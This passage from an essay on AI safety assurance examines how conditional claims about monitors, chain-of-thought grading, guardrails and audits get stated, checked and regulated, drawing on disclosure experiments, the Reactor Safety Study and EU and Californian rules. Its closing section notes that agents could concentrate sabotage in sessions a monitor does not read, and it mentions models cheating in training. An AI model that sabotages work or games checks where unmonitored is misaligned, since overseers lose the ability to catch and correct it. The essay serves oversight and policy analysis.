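Printing the numbers beside the IPCC's probability words helped, and for the most extreme words it doubled the share of answers that matched the IPCC's definitions. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of people gave matching percentages even with the numbers in front of them. Budescu suggested to them that some readers could not set aside their own views about the climate. Budescu (2016) also advised the IPCC to let authors give a narrower range, such as "likely (65%–75%)", if the evidence supports it.

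These readers took strong wording to be weaker than the authors intended, whereas a writer who deletes a qualifier makes the claim stronger. Both could happen to DeepMind's "almost certainly incapable", which one reader might interpret as about 70% sure and another might repeat as "could not". A number beside the phrase would make both mistakes easier to notice.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

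In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied a different kind of warning, the disclosure of a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, which involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some estimated the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds. Others, the advisers, examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator.

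The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy, but paid others more if the estimator guessed too high. For some of the advisers with this conflict of interest, a note in large, bold type below the advice disclosed it to the estimator.

| How the adviser earned more | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's private estimate |
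|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Under $1 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | Over $7 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration and raised the average advice by $4, so estimators would have had to discount it by another $4 to cancel the effect. Cain and colleagues concluded that people generally do not discount biased advice as much as they should.

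They proposed two explanations and examined both in a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

#### Replications and conflicting results

In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the main study from the 2011 paper, using house prices. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. As in the original study, she found that disclosure had little or no effect on how advisees behaved, including how much they discounted the advice. When she pooled the two studies, though, advisees were financially worse off with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure affects advisers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it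 affects how advisees use the advice. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists hers as the only replication of the 2011 paper.

For *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They too concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

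Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that this happened because advisers who gave biased advice in those experiments were plainly lying. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback after each round often exposed advice outside that range. In another, by Church and Kuang, an investor could have an adviser punished, and this always worked if the adviser had given bad advice. Real advisers can usually claim they made an honest mistake.

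Cain was defending his own research, but Church and Kuang acknowledged this limitation too. The two sets of results are compatible if disclosure restrains advisers only when the recipient can later find out whether the advice was false.

Disclosure requirements can also change the behavior that people would have to disclose. Medical Xpress (2014) described research by Sah and Loewenstein on advisers who could choose to avoid a conflict of interest, such as doctors who can refuse gifts from drug companies. Having to disclose conflicts led these advisers to avoid them. A rule that AI developers must report when graders see a model's chain of thought might similarly encourage developers to keep graders from seeing it, although this research did not test such a rule.

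#### How a stated assumption differs

Readers of a disclosed conflict of interest learn about a motive, but not which part of the advice is wrong or by how much. A stated assumption, such as "no grader saw the chain of thought", identifies a fact that the conclusion depends on, and someone with access to the training records can check it. Independent researchers may also gain nothing if readers overlook an assumption, whereas the advisers earned more when estimators guessed high. A company that publishes safety claims about its own products is closer to the advisers' position.

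Stated assumptions and disclosed conflicts of interest leave the reader with a similar task. According to Cain's dissertation, disclosure works only if recipients can judge how much the problem has affected the information, can correct for it, and can also correct for any harm the disclosure itself does. Someone who reads that a system is safe under five assumptions has to judge and correct for their effect, usually without knowing how likely each assumption is to hold. The disclosure may also do harm, because an author who has listed the limitations in an appendix may feel free to write a bolder headline. That would be a form of moral licensing, but the experiments on conflicts of interest do not show that it happens with assumptions.

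### Why analysts give a single figure

Analysts sometimes leave out conditions because they would rather give one firm answer. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018), the economist Charles Manski uses "incredible certitude" to mean reporting exact predictions or estimates that the evidence cannot support. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives the US Congress a single estimate, called a "score", of a proposed law's effect on the federal budget.

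In March 2017 the CBO and Congress's tax analysts estimated that a bill to repeal part of President Obama's health reforms would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. They wrote that the estimate was uncertain, because it was hard to predict how states, insurers, employers and patients would respond, and that they had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes. But they did not give a range, so a member of Congress could not tell whether $200 billion was almost as likely as $337 billion or almost impossible.

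Manski cites another economist, Alan Auerbach, who wrote that an honest analyst making similar estimates for tax changes could often report a number half or twice as large. If that were true of the 2017 score, the range would run from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

In a column for VoxEU, Manski calls such scores "conventional certitudes", predictions that people generally accept as true but that may not be. In *Broken Budgeting*, Sarin (2026) describes the scores as "so dispositive of policy outcomes" that they influence whether members of Congress will vote. Kling argues that politicians and journalists fail to appreciate the limits of the models behind the scores.

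Analysts have several reasons to avoid giving ranges. In 1963 the economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote that government statistical offices feared losing funding if Congress doubted their numbers. An econometrician told Manski in 1988 that clients need a single number, and a former CBO director told him in 2010 that Congress would be highly displeased if the CBO expressed uncertainty in its scores. Manski adds that academia rewards strong, novel findings, which tempts researchers to make assumptions they can't defend. He acknowledges that much of his evidence for this account is offhand remarks.

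#### The case for ranges

Manski recommends that researchers start with assumptions weak enough for most people to accept and report what follows from them, which is usually a range. They can then add stronger assumptions and show readers how much each one narrows the range.

The same method applies to the earlier example of a system that has a 0.99 probability of being safe if five independent assumptions all hold, each 90% likely. Without further information, the probability of safety lies between about 0.58 and 0.99. If engineers confirm two of the assumptions, the minimum rises to about 0.72, and if they confirm all five, it reaches 0.99. A report that gave these three results would be more useful than one that gave 0.99 and listed the five assumptions underneath.

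Manski suggests that the CBO give a low and a high score, for example with a 10% chance that the true result falls below the low score and a 10% chance that it exceeds the high one. The CBO could still give a single figure within the range. One of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues supports keeping that figure. Readers trusted a range with a central estimate about as much as the estimate alone, but trusted a range without one less.

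Manski also considers the objection that people cannot cope with uncertainty. He replies that extreme intolerance of it is rare, since at most 7% of people ever have the anxiety disorder that includes it. This reply is weak because people can dislike uncertainty without having a disorder. The trust experiments are better evidence that people can cope, since ordinary readers tolerated ranges well.

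### When decision-makers can use a simple answer

An official has to approve a system or refuse it, and a range may not be enough to decide between them. Some rules also need an exact figure. Manski gives the example of the census, since Congress needs a single population figure for each state to allocate seats. He accepts that need but points out that an agency can supply the figure and still explain how far off it might be.

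Considering every possibility also takes effort, so it can be reasonable to act as if an assumption were true. Manski works out when. Let α be the probability that the assumption holds, and score every outcome from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). If the assumption holds, the best option scores u and the next best scores v. If the assumption fails, the option that looked best might score 0 while another scores 1. The most that anyone could gain on average by considering the other possibilities is therefore:

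αv + (1 − α) − αu

If the result is zero or less, no other option can do better on average. If u is 0.9 and v is 0.6, the official can safely act on the assumption when it is at least 77% likely. If it is 59% likely, which is the chance that all five assumptions hold, acting on it could do up to 0.23 worse on average than another option.

The formula requires the assumption to be much more likely when a catastrophe is possible. The scale must then include the catastrophe at 0, so the gap between two ordinary outcomes, such as releasing a product now or next month, becomes very small. If the gap between u and v is 0.01, the assumption has to be more than 99% likely before the official can ignore the alternatives. A simple answer may be good enough for a decision with limited consequences, but it is harder to justify when the worst outcome is severe.

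Manski also points out that someone who treats an assumption as certain has no reason to fund research that would test it, or to spread the risk across several options. An official who takes for granted that monitoring works would see no point in funding a second safeguard.

### What makes a stated assumption usable

A long list of caveats can be as hard to use as no list. If a company names 30 limitations in no particular order, the list doesn't show which one could overturn its conclusion. Length may not be the only problem, though, because the limitations sections that Yavchitz and colleagues tested named only one to four weaknesses and still had no measurable effect. Some ways of making assumptions easier to use are supported by the experiments, and others only by reasoning.

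The evidence is mixed, but specific wording seems to help people understand a statement more than it helps them correct for the problem it describes. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, giving a range made readers see a number as less certain, whereas adding the word "estimated" did not. Numbers also helped people interpret the IPCC's words. But Cain's dissertation reports an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the person who suggested it wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read only that this person "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and neither kind of warning made a significant difference.

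**Ranking by importance.** None of these experiments compared ranked lists with unranked ones, so the case for ranking assumptions by importance is an inference. The least certain assumption isn't always the most important. Suppose one assumption has a 10% chance of failing, and its failure would lower the probability of safety from 0.99 to 0.90. Another has only a 2% chance of failing, but its failure would lower that probability from 0.99 to 0.30. Taken separately, the first reduces the overall probability of safety by 0.009 and the second by about 0.014, so the second should be listed first even though it is less likely to fail.

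Stating an assumption may help more when readers can test it, though the evidence for this is indirect. Disclosure reduced bias in the experiments where recipients could discover and punish bad advice, which suggests that writers are more careful when readers can catch their errors. But those experiments concerned motives and money, and Cain and Banker doubt that recipients are often in that position. Readers can at least partly test DeepMind's four-month limit by checking the date.

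Adams and colleagues' trial provides the best evidence for stating an assumption in the sentence that people will quote. News headlines and main claims often followed the wording of the press release, while most stories dropped a separate caveat. However, the strongest figures come from the non-randomised comparison, and the researchers tested the simple difference between "may increase" and "increases". They expected their conclusions to apply to other kinds of caution but noted that nobody had confirmed this.

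A writer could include the conditions in the claim itself by reporting that the monitor in Baker and colleagues' study "caught 95% of two simple kinds of cheating in one training run". Someone could still shorten that to "caught 95% of cheating", but they would have to delete "two simple kinds of" from the middle rather than just end the quotation early.

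## Who has to check the assumptions

Even when the sentence that everyone quotes includes a finding's condition, that condition may be false, so someone has to check whether it holds. One view is that authors have done enough once they state their conditions. Another is that whoever relies on a claim must verify its conditions. A third is that an outside body has to check them, because often only the developer can see the relevant facts.

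### Authors, users and outside checkers

The case for asking no more of authors is practical. A researcher who tests a monitor on one model cannot know which companies will adopt it or who will try to evade it. If authors had to answer for every later use of their results, many would publish less. But asking no more of them works only if readers act on the conditions they read, and the limitations sections that Yavchitz and colleagues tested had no measurable effect on clinicians' confidence. Readers also need some way to find out whether a condition holds.

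Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) say in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that researchers must make the assumptions and limits of a result available to the people who will rely on it, and that those people must understand what the result supports.

Their own result is a good test of this. A guardrail is a filter that blocks a model's forbidden outputs, and a policy is decidable if some algorithm can always work out whether an output breaks it. They prove that if a language model can produce every finite string of text, a perfect guardrail exists only for decidable policies. A ban on programs that would take a harmful action when run is not decidable, so any guardrail for it on such a model will block some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through.

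The proof depends on a condition that real models don't meet. They stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and a perfect guardrail exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. The theorem also sets no minimum for how often a guardrail errs in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues state both limits, but their executive summary opens by calling any general assurance of a perfect guardrail "simply an impossibility" and gives the condition a paragraph later. A company could quote that opening to excuse a poor guardrail, and a campaigner could quote it to argue that guardrails are useless, though the theorem supports neither conclusion.

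Users also know things that authors cannot. Let α be the chance that a given use of the model comes from an adversary, σ the chance that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guardrail, and λ the least damage that output would do. The expected loss per use is at least:

α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an adversary, who succeeds 10% of the time and does at least $10 million of damage each time. The expected loss is then at least $100 per use, however rarely the guardrail errs on ordinary requests. The guardrail's designer can estimate the 10% success rate by testing, but the organisation that deploys it is better placed to judge who its users are and what they could damage.

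A duty to verify is meaningless if the user cannot carry it out. Amer and colleagues accept this, arguing that anyone who oversees a system needs enough information, time and authority to question or refuse it, and that blaming a person after a failure does not show that they had these. Sometimes no amount of effort would be enough. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered from published documents that its training code had been reading its models' reasoning.

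A developer's own staff have the information but may lack the authority. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework. In that version, the chief executive or a deputy appoints the company's Safety Advisory Group, may reject its recommendations and may decide without it, although a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requests some evaluations but demands none. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it. Hardly any voluntary policy would meet that strict standard, but their point about authority doesn't depend on it.

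An outside body has weaknesses too. It may see only what the developer chooses to show it, and the few people qualified to do the work often have ties to the companies. It also can't know how each customer will use a model. Who should check a condition therefore depends on what the condition is.

| Condition | Who is in a position to check it |
|---|---|
| The tests resemble actual use | The organisation that deploys the model, if the developer publishes the tests |
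| Attackers are no more capable than the testers assumed | The organisation that deploys the model, with help from security agencies |
| The model has to write out long reasoning | The developer, or an outsider who can examine the design or interview staff |
| No grader saw the reasoning during training | The developer, or an outsider with access to training records |
| The claim has not expired | Any reader, if the claim has a date |

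### The Reactor Safety Study

Outside checking can also be slow, even when the reviewers have good access and the regulator listens to them. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, by a team under MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. The team used event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault such as a broken pipe. They combined these with fault trees, which work backwards from a safety system's failure to the component failures that could cause it. By multiplying the probabilities along each path, they estimated a chance of about one in 20,000 per year that a given reactor's core would melt.

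Most people learned about the study from its executive summary, which compared the danger from 100 reactors with more familiar dangers. It put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles, and likened the risk of a very deadly reactor accident to that of a meteor strike. Small-print notes to the charts gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

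In 1975, before the final version came out, an American Physical Society group led by Harold Lewis reviewed the draft and reported that it had no confidence in the absolute values of the probabilities. In 1977, after criticism in Congress, the NRC asked Lewis to lead a formal review, which he completed in September 1978.

Lewis's group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the margins of error were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were faulty, and the study's team had struggled to put numbers on common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. Such failures violate the independence premise discussed earlier, in this case the assumption that backup systems fail independently. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama caused a failure of this kind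 in March 1975.

The reviewers praised the study's method as a substantial advance and wanted the regulator to use it more. They criticised the executive summary much more severely, calling it "a poor description of the contents of the report" that had lent itself to misuse. They also found the full report so hard to follow that a reader could barely trace a single calculation through it, so the assumptions were hard to check even though they had been published.

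In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It also agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. This correction came three years and three months after the study was published. Most of the delay was in getting a review started and finished, since the NRC acted four months after Lewis's report.

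About ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One accident can't show that a probability of one in 20,000 was wrong. But the full study had listed small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident. People who remembered only the meteor comparison had missed those findings, which could have helped them.

AI developers would find three years far too long, since several generations of models can be released and replaced in that time. DeepMind gave its own safety case only four months. The nuclear reviewers were also examining a finished study of reactors whose designs changed slowly, an advantage that AI reviewers may lack.

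### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union and California have both placed duties relevant to conditional claims on developers of the most advanced models. The EU's duties are in its AI Act and in a code of practice that offers one way to comply with the Act. California's are in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
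| Who checks | The developer, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | The developer, with the state's Attorney General able to sue |
| What they can see | The AI Office gets test results and the reasons for release; evaluators get the model and its chains of thought | The public gets documents that the developer may redact; a state office gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
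| When | Before release, and again if the justification weakens | At or before release, with a yearly review of the safety framework |
| If a premise fails | The developer must reassess the risk and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A false or misleading statement can bring a penalty of up to $1 million |

#### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool. A developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

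The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report with a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.

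That amounts to a duty to make a conditional safety claim and name its conditions. A company whose justification relied on monitoring a model's reasoning would presumably have to list a change of architecture and the grading of reasoning text as changes that could invalidate it. But the duty does not require a test, threshold or date for each condition, so a company could write that its justification would fail if the model's abilities rose substantially, and nobody could tell when that had happened.

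The AI Office sees much more than the public does. Signatories must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, and give all test results relevant to the risks, with a description of how they ran and scored each test. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. But a fault that affected 8% of the samples would appear in at least one of five only about 34% of the time. And because the samples come from evaluations, they might not show a fault in training at all.

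A signatory gives outside evaluators free access to the model, to its chains of thought if it has any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless it shows that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Signatories must reassess their safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that it has become inadequate. A company that doesn't look for problems will seldom have such grounds, so the Code also requires monitoring after release and gives the study of hidden chains of thought as an example. Signatories must also update their reports to the AI Office if something materially undermines the justification. If the risks are no longer acceptable, they must act before going further,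 by recalling the model if necessary, and then assess the risks again.

In most cases the developer decides whether a condition has failed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the Code at least requires signatories to assign and document who owns, monitors and oversees systemic risks at every level of the organisation.

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against these developers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code states that following it does not prove compliance with the Act.

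Whether the AI Office can use what it receives depends on its staff. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They praised the existing staff but noted that "they are not many" and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They had assumed the chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold that triggers the duties.

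#### The ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 prohibits a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If the company also has annual revenue above $500 million, the prohibition extends to such statements about whether it follows its own safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

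An exception covers a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company tells the public that no grader has seen its model's reasoning, presents this as a protection against catastrophe, and later finds that some graders had seen it. Even though the company believed its statement, it would still have to show that the belief was reasonable, which could be hard if a few hours of inspection would have exposed the error. The exception therefore gives companies a reason to check before they speak.

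The word "misleading" matters as much as "false", because a company could mislead people about a risk with a true figure, for example by advertising a 99% detection rate without mentioning that it came from an artificial test. The omission would have to be material, and a court would have to decide whether it was.

Developers can reduce their legal exposure by making vaguer claims, but only up to a point. By the time they release a new model, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why. An earlier version of the bill would have made them hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

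SB 53 also does not cover the journalists, investors and officials who shorten a developer's claim. The ban would not have applied to the "black box" statement, because the venture capital firm that made it does not train frontier models.

### Laws on auditors and audits

In September 2026 California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Legislators had been working on the subject since 2025 through two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, whose original versions took quite different approaches. Bills often change before they become law, so those versions are a guide to the choices legislators face rather than to anyone's current duties.

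As introduced, SB 813 would have had the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The Attorney General could have withdrawn an organisation's approval, for instance if advances in the technology had made its methods obsolete, so a failed assumption would have had a legal consequence. The risk was that developers, who would have been paying for certificates that protected them in court, could have looked for the least demanding certifier.

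The original version of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. It also barred them from knowingly misrepresenting material facts when preparing an audit report. Such rules make an audit more trustworthy but do not require any developer to commission one or to open its training records.

Illinois took up audits in SB 315 in 2026. In July, six members of the U.S. House of Representatives from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. The Business Times reported that the Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. But a security audit may not cover the premises of a safety claim. An auditor could confirm that a model is hard to steal without checking whether its developer had rewarded it for reasoning that looked innocent.

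In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. Agreement was somewhat higher, at 70% to 91%, for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. The survey collected these opinions before most of these rules existed, and it did not measure what audits have achieved.

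### Reproducibility as a condition of publication

Scientific conferences could also do some of the checking. In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, set reproducibility standards for papers that make safety claims about the most advanced models. They argued that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible.

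| Type of claim | Example | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of a benchmark's harmful prompts | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
| Reduction in bad behaviour | Training cuts toxic outputs by 80% | The system that assigned training rewards, and the evaluation code |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no significant help with weapons of mass destruction | The test procedure and the reason for the threshold |
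| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method and independent access |

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe these gaps as typical but do not count them. They cite an index of transparency among AI developers, in which the sector averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025. According to the index, no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

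Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in the paper. For each, they would specify which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards and monitoring, and what remained uncertain. By default, they would publish everything another researcher would need to repeat the test. If publication would be dangerous, a panel of five to seven independent experts would examine the material in confidence and publish a short statement on whether it supported the claim. If even confidential review were impossible, authors could mention the result as background but could not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

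The proposal gives an invented example of what such a panel might find, in which researchers claim that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons. The panel accepts this within the stated limits but attaches three caveats. The automated judge disagreed with the majority of human judges about 8% of the time, and the researchers did not allow for this in their calculation. They also did not test the model as an agent with tools, or check whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. A reader could not have discovered any of these problems from the abstract alone.

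#### Cost, secrecy and security

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the panel would need 40 to 60 hours to review one paper, or 200 to 300 hours for a trial with five. Their estimate excludes the cost of secure facilities, which they assume a partner such as a national AI safety institute would pay for. A shared review could still save work overall. If 100 organisations each spent 50 hours checking the same claim, they would spend 5,000 hours on what one panel could do in 50, and most of them would lack access to the confidential material.

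Companies have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published set of prompts about weapons could help someone build one, and a model may learn the answers to any test that ends up in its training data. Confidential review mostly avoids these problems but creates a risk of leaks. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose logging every access to the material, forbidding local copies, and excluding reviewers who have worked with the authors in the previous five years. Such rules reduce the risk but shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

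A harder objection is that companies can publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that developers want the legitimacy of peer review and submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS. But their main example, the release of Claude Mythos Preview, counts against this. Anthropic supported that release with self-published reports, and a conference has no power over those. The proposal could improve the research that system cards cite, but it would not change the system cards themselves.

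### A condition with an owner

Amer and colleagues suggest that a sound assurance should identify the rules and actions it covers, separate proved results from measured ones, and name who can respond if an assumption turns out to be wrong. The table illustrates this for a single condition, using an invented company and invented figures.

| Element | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company's monitor catches 90% of staged sabotage attempts in the agent sessions it reads |
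| Condition | The monitor reads at least 99% of all agent sessions |
| Owner | The head of security, who has the power to suspend the agents |
| Test | An outside auditor starts 299 harmless, secretly marked sessions, chosen at random from all the systems where agents run, and checks that the monitor read every one |
| Date | 1 March 2027, then every three months, and before agents start work on any new system |
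| Consequence | If the monitor misses a session, or the date passes without a test, the company suspends agents on the affected systems, stops counting the monitor as a safeguard, and posts a correction wherever it published the claim |

As with the 299 trials in the first section, a perfect result gives 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of sessions. Missing the date has a consequence because otherwise the easiest way to preserve a claim would be to delay testing it. The correction has to appear beside the original claim because people who saw the claim may never see a notice published elsewhere.

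A test this strict will sometimes fail a company that meets the condition. If the monitor reads 99.9% of sessions, it will miss at least one of the 299 about a quarter of the time. The company could run a larger test that allows a few misses, or improve the monitor's coverage until failures become rare. It should choose before the test, since a company that picks the rule after seeing the result can nearly always find one it passes.

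If the monitor reads 99% of sessions and catches 90% of the sabotage in them, it catches about 89% of sabotage overall. But this assumes that sabotage is no more common in the sessions it doesn't read. If agents learned which systems the monitor doesn't cover, they could do all their sabotage there, and the monitor would catch none of it. The company would have to list this assumption as a separate condition, and the auditor's harmless sessions could not test it.
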